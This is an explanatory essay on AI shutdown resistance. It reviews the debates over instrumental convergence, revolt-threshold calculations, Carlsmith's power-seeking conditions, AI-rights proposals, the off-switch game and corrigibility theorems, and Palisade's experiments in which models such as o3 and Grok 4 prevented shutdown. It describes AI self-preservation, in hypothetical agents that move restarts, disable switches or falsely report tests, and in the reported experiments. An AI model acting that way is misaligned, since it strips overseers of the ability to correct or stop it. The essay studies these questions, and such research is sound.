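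LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where designers were too foolish to include safeguards. He said a car without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds cars that way. If designers missed something, he said, they could add new terms to the objective, much as education and laws shape what people aim at. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine specialised in stopping the first.

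These arguments are about whether people can control the incentive, not whether it exists. LeCun's remark that the robot's self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived implies that the robot had some until then. That is hard to reconcile with his article's claim that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved, unless the claim is only about *instincts*. In that case, the claim is probably true but doesn't answer Russell.

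Two of LeCun's other replies do concern the incentive itself. In one, he claimed that instrumental subgoals are weak and offered orangutans as evidence, since they aren't social and don't try to dominate. But Scientific American describes orangutans as living largely alone, and a solitary animal has little to gain by dominating others. The same article reports that males occasionally fight over access to females. So orangutans' behaviour fits the idea that animals compete for dominance when they gain from it.

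His other reply to Russell was that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. People trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. Machines that could invent new strategies to reach a goal existed only in games and simple simulations. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019 and a better reason for calm than the argument about elephants, but it is now out of date because software agents change their plans when a step fails. His distinction between the objective used in training and whatever a trained system goes on to pursue, which Turner also draws, holds up better.

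By February 2026, Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether AI should have goals at all. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog post, reproduces a text reporting that Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. He reportedly said that goals would give a system drives and desires and could bias it in dangerous ways. The blog presents this as one side of a "goals vs. no goals" debate with LeCun. LeCun presumably took the other side, since he said in 2019 that autonomous systems would need an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave.

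Bengio's proposal accounts for Russell's argument better than the missing-motive objection does. If a goal is enough to make a machine protect itself, a machine with a goal but no emotions will still do so. Leaving out the goal might prevent this.

### A missile, a chess program and a planner

A heat-seeking missile measures the direction of a plane's hot engine and adjusts its fins to keep heading towards it, even when the plane turns. This is feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener put at the centre of his theory of control. Pinker describes how Wiener applied the idea even to societies, whose laws, customs and media help them ward off disorder and pursue goals. Feedback can steer a system towards a result even if the system as a whole has no feelings.

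The missile has no evolved instincts, no desires and nothing to lose. It is still dangerous to the pilot it is chasing, but it does nothing to save itself and succeeds by blowing itself up, as all three versions of the missing-motive objection predict. This doesn't show that the objection is right and Russell's argument is wrong, because Russell's argument doesn't predict self-preservation here either. Staying intact until impact would help the missile hit the plane, but it detects heat rather than threats to itself, and it doesn't compare plans, so it isn't a goal-directed system in the sense used here.

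A chess program protects its king throughout the game and will give up any other piece to do so. Yet if somebody reaches for the power cable, it keeps calculating its next move, even though losing power would also end its game.

The chess program protects its king but not its power cable because it represents the king's position, can work out which moves put the king in danger, and can choose different ones. The cable appears nowhere in the program's calculations, and no legal chess move would protect it. A lack of feelings can't explain the difference, since the program has no fear of either checkmate or being switched off.

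Jaeger says that algorithms operate in a "small world", a fixed set of variables and rules in which every problem has a starting state, a target state and a limited set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where they first have to work out what the problem is. In his terms, the chess program's small world includes the king but not the cable.

Now suppose that engineers add one action to that world, locking the program's plug into the socket. This takes time off the clock, which cuts the program's chance of winning a completed game from 60% to 59%. In reality there is a 5% chance that someone will pull out an unlocked plug during the game, which counts as a loss. If the program's model doesn't include this danger, it compares 60% with 59% and leaves the plug unlocked. If the model does include it, leaving the plug unlocked gives a 0.95 × 60% = 57% chance of winning,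 which is less than 59%, so the program locks it. The goal, the available actions and the real danger are the same in both cases, and only the program's information differs.

Without the lock, the program might still be able to reduce the danger once it knew about it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance at each move that the power will fail. A slow plan that wins 60% of completed games in 60 moves then wins about 56.5% of the time, while a quick attack that wins 58% in 20 moves wins about 56.9%, so the program would choose the quick attack. Its moves would be ordinary chess, and an observer might never guess that the power supply had influenced the choice.

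The third case is a planner whose model includes its own continued operation. For example, a software agent might have a week's worth of records to sort and see on the office calendar that someone will restart its server on Thursday. It can predict that the restart will stop the job halfway. It might save its progress and resume on Friday, ask for a later restart, or, if it has permission to edit the calendar, move the restart without asking.

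| System | Does it represent the threat? | Can it do anything about it? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | No | No, it can only steer towards heat | Destroys itself on reaching the target |
| Chess program, threat to its king | Yes | Yes, by choosing its moves | Protects the king |
| Ordinary chess program, threat to its cable | No | No | Ignores the cable |
| Chess program with a plug lock and a model of the danger | Yes | Yes | Locks the plug if the risk is worth the time |
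| Planner that knows about the restart | Yes | Yes | Saves its work, asks for a delay or prevents the restart |

The chess case therefore shows that Omohundro was wrong to expect self-protection from advanced systems "of any design", because a program can play superb chess and have no way to stop someone unplugging it. But the missing-motive objection is also wrong about why the program is harmless. Pursuing a goal leads a system to protect itself only if it represents the threat and can act on it. Engineers can produce self-protection by supplying those two things, without adding any feelings.

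The queen is also a good test of LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are weak. A chess program usually guards its queen closely, but only because she helps it win, and it sacrifices her at once when that wins the game. A machine can easily drop an instrumental goal that stops being useful, but the goal need not be weak before then. This supports LeCun's point about the robot that has delivered its coffee, but not his hope that the robot would be easier to stop on the way.

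### What each objection predicts

The evolutionary objection predicts that a machine won't seek survival or dominance for its own sake merely because it is intelligent, and the chess program supports this. The prediction fails only if it is extended to machines that protect themselves as a means to another goal. The planner didn't evolve either, but Thursday's restart still affects which plan it chooses.

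Searle's objection gives us almost no basis for predicting behaviour, because he accepts that a computer can do many of the same things without consciousness. His argument is about whether the planner's incentive should be called a "motive". If the planner has no experiences, it would be odd to call it selfish or to feel sorry for it when the server restarts. But an engineer who needs the server to restart on time has the same problem whether or not the incentive is called a motive.

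Jaeger's claim that nothing *matters* to an algorithm is, like Searle's claim, about what to call its behaviour. But he also claims that algorithms can't get beyond a small world, which would limit what they can do. If this is true, it is reassuring, because a machine confined to the variables its makers gave it would miss most of the ways people might interrupt it. Jaeger drew this conclusion himself in 2023, when he called it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general AI would run free outside its preconfigured environment.

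But Jaeger also says that a small world can be very big, and it can include an off switch without including everything. The text that language models learn from mentions power cables, server restarts, impatient owners and machines unplugged by accident. A model doesn't need to redefine its problem from scratch, which Jaeger thinks only organisms can do, to recognize that a shutdown on the calendar would interrupt an unfinished job. His claim may still be right about threats that nobody has described, but the threats that matter most for shutdown are among the most ordinary and best documented.

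Feelings don't guarantee a revolt either. The Fuchikomas have emotions and wants, and they decided against revolting because they would gain nothing from it. Feelings can change which outcomes an agent prefers, but the agent still has to see a way to bring those outcomes about.

### Human drives learned from text

The evolutionary objection has another weakness, which was less obvious in 2019. AI systems never went through natural selection, but language models learn from text written by a species that did. People have written a great deal about fear of death, wounded pride, ambition and revenge. To predict the next line of a story in which a prisoner begs for his life, a model has to learn something about how frightened people talk and what they try. When developers later give such a model tasks to carry out, it may behave in the same way itself.

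Pinker complained that people project human psychology onto machines. That would be a mistake with a calculator or a chess program, but the developers of a language model have in effect done some of the projecting themselves, by training it on what people wrote. The evolutionary objection could therefore be right that drives for survival and dominance come from evolution but wrong that machines will lack them, because a model could acquire them from human writing.

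Jaeger's own theory makes this more plausible. He regards language models as impressive mimics with no real agency, and he proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". But a good mimic of a frightened person might do some of what a frightened person does, including lying to whoever is about to switch it off. Jaeger quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning about "counterfeit people", and he is mainly concerned that machines will deceive people about what they are. If the machines can also send emails and delete files, they may imitate people's actions too.

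This would be a different cause from the one Russell described. Suppose a robot's job is to check that an emergency cut-out works, which it can do only by letting the cut-out switch it off. A robot that protects itself solely for the sake of its task will trigger the cut-out, since the task requires it. One that has picked up a human dread of death may hesitate, make excuses or falsely report that it has already done the test.

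The two causes also call for different remedies. Developers might weaken a copied fear by changing the training text or by teaching the model that it is a different kind of thing from the people who wrote that text. That would do little about a task-completion incentive, which needs no human example. Telling the robot that complying with a shutdown takes priority over fetching the coffee addresses that incentive directly, as a similar instruction did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a model playing a frightened character might not comply.

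Human text can also contribute to the incentive that Russell described. From the same novels and manuals, a model can learn how people behave when they are afraid and that machines stop working when someone unplugs them. The coffee robot's reasoning requires only the fact about unplugging, which a model could learn without acquiring the fear.

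## When resisting humans would serve a machine's goal

A machine that can foresee an interruption still has to work out whether resisting is worth the risk. The Fuchikomas asked what they would gain from a revolt and decided they would gain nothing. A short calculation generalizes their question and shows which facts about a machine could change the answer.

### The revolt threshold

Suppose that robots that lose a revolt are left with nothing they value, so losing is worth 0 to them. Let *S* be the value of their present arrangement, *W* the value of winning and *p* their chance of winning. A revolt is then worth *p* × *W* on average, so it is better than the present arrangement only if *p* is greater than *S*/*W*, the revolt threshold.

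Three cases with invented numbers show how much the threshold can vary. Content robots, like the Fuchikomas, already have nearly everything they want, so they value their present situation at 0.95 and winning at 1. They gain from a revolt only if their chance of winning is above 95%. Robots whose owners plan to scrap them next week value their situation at 0.10, because they have a small hope of a reprieve, so their threshold is 10%. Robots that are as comfortable as the content ones but have an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would value control of the world's factories at 100, so their threshold is 0.95/100, or just under 1%.

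A failed revolt can also be worse than achieving nothing. If failure is worth *F*, the threshold becomes (*S* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*). Revolting may also be bad for the robots whether they win or lose, perhaps because they dislike hurting people.

| Robots | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −1 | If failure is worth 0 and revolting costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 95% | 97.5% | A revolt never pays |
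| Facing the scrapyard | 10% | 55% | 30% |
| Open-ended goal | 0.95% | 1.9% | 1.15% |

Making failure worse matters most for the robots facing the scrapyard, which otherwise have almost nothing to lose. A mild dislike of violence rules out a revolt by the content robots, but it hardly affects the robots with an open-ended goal, because 0.2 is tiny compared with 100.

Good behaviour reveals little about which of these groups a robot belongs to. If the chance of winning is only 0.5%, none of the three groups will revolt, so they will all look obedient to their owners. The groups will behave differently only when the chance of winning rises.

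The threshold also depends on which action the robots are considering. Take the robot guarding a building when a mechanic arrives at midnight to switch it off. It could ask the mechanic to come back at dawn. If the mechanic refuses, the robot is no worse off than if it had said nothing, so *F* equals *S*, the threshold is zero, and asking is worthwhile however slim the chance of success. Quietly locking the door is riskier, because people who catch the robot doing that may stop trusting it, but the robot still has far less to lose than it would in a revolt. So a machine might not accept every interruption, even when a revolt wouldn't serve its goal.

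### Carlsmith's conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out the conditions that must hold before a comparison like this one leads an AI to "go rogue", which means seeking power in ways its makers did not intend and would object to. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

An AI meets the agency conditions if it can make plans and choose between them, its planning drives what it does, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers going rogue at all. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects on the world. People also fail some of these conditions, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.

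An AI might not consider going rogue because it would reject the idea anyway, or because it has overlooked something it would want to do. Most employees have never thought about embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. But a man with no conscience might just fail to notice that he could rob his elderly neighbour at a profit. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on an oversight, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent machine continuing to make a mistake by its own standards.

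The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and that it cares about a period long enough for it to get power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it may not have time.

The incentive conditions correspond closely to the threshold. In Carlsmith's example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job and salary (Carlsmith's *satisfaction*, *S* in the calculation above), how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend it on the run under a new name (*ambition*, *W*), how much she objects to lying and stealing (*inhibition*, the cost of revolting), and how much she fears prison (*failure aversion*, how far *F* lies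 below the present arrangement).

The list is useful because it separates several ways of preventing the same behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do and the consequences of doing it. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft hard to get away with. He thinks AI safety research has focused too much on extreme solutions, such as an AI people could trust with any amount of power or safeguards that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives.

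Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because customers want assistants that can complete week-long projects or help to run a company. He is much less sure about the incentives. He says the classic argument for catastrophe avoids this difficulty by assuming a superintelligence that can take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a machine is very unlikely to fail, and if it objects to one route, it can usually find another. This puts *p* close to 1, and at 0.99 even the content robots would revolt, because their threshold is 0.95. Without that assumption, it is not enough to show that power would be useful, and Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report was somewhat guilty of skipping this step.

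One objection is that nobody knows how to measure an AI's satisfaction or ambition, so the framework can't yet be used to predict what a particular system will do. The framework may also leave out the real cause of resistance. Carlsmith sets aside AIs that value power for its own sake because training happened to reward it, and he assumes that going rogue is a rational choice for the AI. Yet a system may resist people because it has copied a character in a novel, or because it overestimates its chances. Whether an overestimate leads to revolt depends on the robots' threshold. If content robots think they have a 40% chance when they really have 20%, they still won't revolt. But if robots with a threshold of 1% think they have a 2% chance when they really have 0.2%, the mistake will start a revolt, and people may get hurt even if it fails.

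### Giving machines something to lose

If a better present arrangement raises the threshold, people might make themselves safer by treating machines better. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose legal reforms based on this idea. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as humans, plan strategically, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. They do not assume that such AIs are conscious.

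Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it. A company has a strong reason to do so if the AI pursues anything but the company's aims, and the AI has a strong reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can either attack or ignore each other. An attack includes any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so a permanent shutdown counts as one. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other ignores it (5,000 rather than 3,000) or attacks (1,000 rather than 0). So both attack, and both do worse than if neither had attacked. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and Salib and Goldstein stress that the result depends on the order of the payoffs rather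 than the exact numbers.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an obvious remedy, giving AIs a right not to be shut down without good reason, is fragile. In their model, the right penalizes humans for exploiting an obedient AI by moving 1,500 from them to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and the humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Neither side wants to change course. But if the payoff for such a one-sided attack, before any transfer, is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which leaves the humans with less than 3,000.

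AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money every time they keep it. Humans who expect the AIs to grow stronger may be tempted to attack while they still can.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much like the rights corporations already have. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, and they can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

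This calculation leaves out *discounting*, the lower weight that people and machines may give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. In their example, trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That may be realistic if humans and AIs make thousands of trades a day, but an AI that expects its company to replace it next month would discount later trades heavily.

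Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation also requires trust. Even when long-run trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust is needed. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it should cooperate only if it puts the chance of a human attack below about 0.1%. If trade is worth 10,000, it should cooperate as long as that chance is below about 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights could show that humans intend to cooperate, and that a record of honoured contracts would build confidence.

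The strongest objection is that rights could raise a machine's chances of winning a revolt as well as the value of peace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robots facing the scrapyard have a 5% chance of winning, which is below their threshold of 10%. Property rights raise the value of their present arrangement from 0.10 to 0.60, and so raise the threshold to 60%. But the robots use their earnings to buy influence and equipment, which raises their chance of winning to 70%, so revolt is now the better choice for them.

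Salib and Goldstein accept that private wealth would make AIs more powerful. They would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and they would refuse AIs rights to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their capabilities private. They also argue that a strong AI would often have reason to keep trading with humans. War destroys resources, and even a machine that does everything better than humans may gain by paying people to maintain its servers while it does more valuable work. They concede that this argument fails for an AI that could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for human labour.

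Human history offers some support for the idea. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumber those that find the opposite by about two to one. This evidence is about people, who can't copy themselves and generally keep needing one another.

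Better treatment also raises the threshold much more for some machines than for others. Increasing the value of the present arrangement from 0.10 to 0.60 raises the threshold of the robots facing the scrapyard from 10% to 60%. The same increase of 0.50 raises the threshold of the robots with an open-ended goal only from 0.95% to 1.45%. To raise their threshold substantially, trade would have to give them a large part of the 100 they could get by winning. A coffee robot poses the opposite problem, since it has little use for wages once it has delivered the coffee.

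### Whether a limited task removes the incentive

Robots with an open-ended goal are dangerous because defeating humans would let them achieve so much more of it. A natural response is to give machines only limited tasks, such as delivering one coffee or making one paperclip, since no amount of power can raise the score above that of a completed job.

Limiting the task gives the robot much less reason to revolt. In the earlier coffee calculation, the robot had an 85.5% chance of success if it left its switch alone. If it overthrew everyone who might switch it off, its chance would rise to 95%, because it would still spill or drop the coffee 5% of the time. A revolt would therefore be worth attempting only if it were more than 90% likely to succeed. Disabling the switch is far easier, and limiting the task doesn't remove the incentive to do that.

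A machine with a limited task can also have reason to take endless precautions. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded. Suppose a machine has made its paperclip but estimates a 1% chance that it made a mistake, and each inspection halves the remaining doubt. The first inspection raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the next by 0.25, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so a machine whose only goal is to maximize the probability of success, and which loses nothing by inspecting, will keep inspecting forever. It might eventually seek better cameras and more computers too.

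Even a small penalty for each inspection stops this. If the penalty equals 0.1 percentage points of success, the machine carries out three inspections and then stops, because a fourth would gain it only 0.0625. A takeover would involve vastly more effort and harm than an inspection, so Bostrom's paperclip maker would attempt one only if it had a route to power that required almost none of either, or a goal that gave no weight to effort, damage and other people's interests. A real paperclip company would presumably want all of these to count, but the designers would have to get them into the machine's goal.

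A deadline also helps, because a robot that cares only about whether the coffee arrives by noon has nothing to protect after that and no use for a plan that takes a year to work. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough that large-scale power-seeking is unlikely to be worthwhile, although helping a company grow for five years or managing somebody's retirement savings may not be. He also warns that training could give an AI longer-term goals than anyone intended. A developer might train an AI to be harmless and get one that wants to minimise harm in the distant future. But before noon, a deadline may make an interruption worse, since the robot has less time to recover.

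*Risk aversion*, a preference for safer results over gambles with the same average, makes a revolt less appealing if the goal is open-ended. Suppose the robots value each extra paperclip less than the one before, so that their satisfaction is the square root of the old values. Winning is then worth 10 instead of 100, the present arrangement is worth about 0.97, and the threshold rises from just under 1% to nearly 10%. But risk aversion makes no difference for a task with only two results, such as coffee or no coffee, because the robot still prefers whichever plan gives the higher chance of coffee. Caution may even lead a robot to disable its switch, if it can do so safely, because leaving the switch alone is riskier.

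Limits on tasks therefore protect better against a revolt than against minor interference. To prevent minor interference, designers would have to change how the robot regards the switch.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

"The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that aims at what the human wants but is unsure what that is. If the human presses the off switch, that is useful evidence of what the human wants, so the robot has a reason to let it happen.

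Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being good for the human, worth +1, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −1. If the robot simply acts, it gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it announces its plan and waits, a human with perfect judgement will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. The robot then gets +1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. Waiting has the highest average, so the robot has a reason to keep its switch working.

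People make mistakes, though. Suppose the human decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then gets 0.6 × (1 − *e*) from good actions the human allows and loses 0.4 × *e* from bad ones the human fails to stop. The average is 0.6 − *e*, which beats acting alone as long as *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 30%, waiting still gives 0.3, but at 50% it gives only 0.1, and the robot does better by bypassing the human.

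The limit of 0.4 equals the chance that the robot is wrong to act. In this example, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to make a mistake. If the robot becomes 99% sure that an action is good, it should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. Giving her an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and she has no idea when to stop it. Their own model of human error assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate. At one setting of their formula, a person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 45% of the time. Because the more frequent mistakes lose little value, the robot has more reason to defer than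 the overall error rate suggests.

This argument holds only if the human's decision to press depends on whether the action is good. If the human allows the action 60% of the time at random, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 from acting at once. The robot would then protect itself from the human as it would from lightning.

The result also depends on strong assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game as one in which the human knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. Real owners often don't know whether a plan is good, especially if the machine understands it better than they do. The robot also learns from experience. After fetching ten thousand coffees, it has less to learn from a person trying to switch it off, so it has less reason to defer unless people also make fewer mistakes.

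Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots serving customers with varying tastes and found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. But an overconfident robot is hard to correct. They also point out that in their model the robot learns what people want only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out what people want, and then decide for itself.

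The off-switch game shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist shutdown, even when it plans perfectly. Engineers would still have to build a machine that aims at what people want and is unsure what that is to the right degree. Uncertainty about other facts, such as where the kitchen is, won't by itself make a robot that aims at coffee defer to people.

### The difficulty with rewarding a shutdown

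Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already tried a more direct approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). They asked whether designers could take an agent with an ordinary goal and add something that made it accept a shutdown, without otherwise changing its behaviour. As Thorstad summarises their definition, a *corrigible* agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

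The obvious addition is a reward for being off after somebody presses the button, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose that a coffee robot is 95% likely to succeed if it keeps running, so running is worth 0.95. If the reward is only 0.5, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and if it is 1, the robot has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening somebody, instead of fetching coffee. Only a reward of exactly 0.95 removes both incentives. If the corridor then floods and the chance of success drops to 0.7, that same reward gives the robot a reason to seek shutdown.

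Soares and his co-authors found a general way to adjust the agent's goal so that the two sides balance. But according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This is weak protection, because an indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken switch, which is one of the four things a corrigible agent is supposed to do. If the quickest way to the kitchen runs over the switch's cable, the robot has no reason to go round it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot would lose something valuable if the cable broke.

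### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons generalizes the problem of balance. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Under the theorem, an agent with even a slight preference for an unpressed button will prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects with the button pressed will try to cause it.

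Suppose an agent values its future at 0.950 if nobody presses the button and at 0.949 if somebody does. Reducing the chance of a press from 10% to 1% raises its expected value by only 0.00009. But the model includes no separate cost of interfering, so the agent would still choose to interfere.

Most of Thornley's assumptions are familiar from the theory of rational choice. The agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it doesn't care how probability is divided between results it finds equally good. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The remaining assumption is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, which a penalty for tampering would make false.

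Thorstad questions the theorem's importance with a story about his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it if left to himself, but he drops it when Thorstad asks. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working and still stop when somebody asks. The story describes well what people want from a machine, but it deals more directly with obeying a request than with avoiding one. A dog that always obeys "drop it" may still learn to eat behind the sofa, where nobody will see him and tell him to stop.

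Thorstad also rejects part of Thornley's aim. He sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. For example, a coffee robot that discovers its battery is about to catch fire should probably ask someone to press its shutdown button.

The theorem applies only when the agent prefers one of the two futures, so Thornley proposes giving agents *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) explains that standard decision theory rules out such preferences by assuming that an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

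Lacking a preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two identical mugs will choose whichever comes with a free biscuit, but someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be undecided if one of the jobs pays £10 more. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that such comparisons can remain unresolved for many reasons, including vague options and the time or cost of working out an answer. It also reports that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, found it hard to tell the two conditions apart.

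The difference could solve the problem of balance for a robot. Suppose the robot prefers two coffees to one if it will run until noon, and six to five if it will run until evening, but has no preference between stopping at noon with two coffees and stopping in the evening with six. Offering it a seventh coffee in the evening doesn't make it prefer to run longer. If it were indifferent between the two options, that one extra coffee would lead it to guard its button. The designers would no longer have to find an exact reward for shutdown and adjust it every time the corridor floods.

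The robot still needs a rule for choosing when it has no preference, because otherwise it could block the button for no reason. A small drawback to blocking might be enough to prevent this. If blocking the button means spilling a coffee, the robot delivers one fewer coffee whether it stops at noon or in the evening. It disprefers that loss in either case, and running longer doesn't make up for it. A robot that compares its options this way would leave the button alone. But if blocking the button also helped it deliver more coffee before noon, it would have a reason to block it.

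Incomplete preferences also complicate choices under uncertainty. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that two attractive rules conflict if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of outcomes. Under independence, a preference between two options should survive when each is mixed with the same chance of some other result. Under negative dominance, an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers at least one possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. An agent can give up one of these rules, so the proof doesn't show that Thornley's proposal fails, and the paper recommends exploring theories that give up independence. But designers can't simply make an agent's preferences incomplete and keep the rest of standard decision theory.

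*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with uncertainty about human wishes. It adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, and lets the robot block its shutdown or cause it. As the title indicates, the paper treats uncertainty and incomplete preferences as complementary. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which some things matter more than any amount of others, so that no quantity of coffee could outweigh a shutdown instruction.

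Thorstad makes a more practical complaint, that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems worse at their work. This could happen with a robot that has no preference about how long it runs. Someone who wants coffee all day would like the robot to recharge before its battery runs out, but recharging takes time and its main benefit is a longer run. Unless the designers find a way to make the robot care about a flat battery without caring about the shutdown button, it may not recharge. Thorstad thinks that working out how much machines resist shutdown, and why, would help people judge whether the loss in performance is worth accepting.

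## Experiments on shutdown and replacement in language models

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into staged situations in which shutdown or replacement threatens them or their work. Many of the models resisted. That supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if they resisted because staying on was useful, and most of the experiments were not designed to show this.

### What a test has to show

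A coffee robot whose only incentive is to complete its task should guard its off switch before it delivers the coffee but not afterward. A good test therefore varies how much staying on helps with the task and keeps everything else the same. To support Bostrom's "wide range" claim, the same pattern must also appear in many different tasks.

Three other things could cause resistance or hide it, so a test has to hold them constant too:

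- **Instruction ambiguity.** A model that has to solve ten problems and also accept a shutdown after five can't do both. If it carries on, it may simply have guessed wrongly which instruction mattered more.
- **Role-play.** A prompt about a doomed AI and a scheming executive reads like fiction, and a model may continue it as a novelist would. This is one way that copying from human writing could show up in an experiment.
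- **Test recognition.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve, which makes it look worse.

Even a clear result from a shutdown experiment would cover only part of the thesis, since a model could resist shutdown without seeking money or computers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking.

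### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research described the best-known shutdown experiment in July 2025 in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade gave each model simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer was about to shut down. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction. A shutdown would have interrupted their work as much as o3's, so a reason to resist was not enough to make them resist.

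Thorstad summarises a larger version of the study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 clearly to accept the shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave that instruction priority over all others.

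Thorstad doesn't find the high rates surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also points out that the stubborn resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, on one task, and that nothing in the task could cause significant harm. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the study, but they matter less to whether an ordinary task can lead a model to resist, because a maths quiz is an ordinary task.

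The instruction's position in the prompt mattered as well as its wording. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and some commenters wondered whether the models had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user. Palisade tested this by moving the instruction into the developer's part of the prompt, but the models resisted more often. Palisade doesn't know why. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the instruction in that position. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model.

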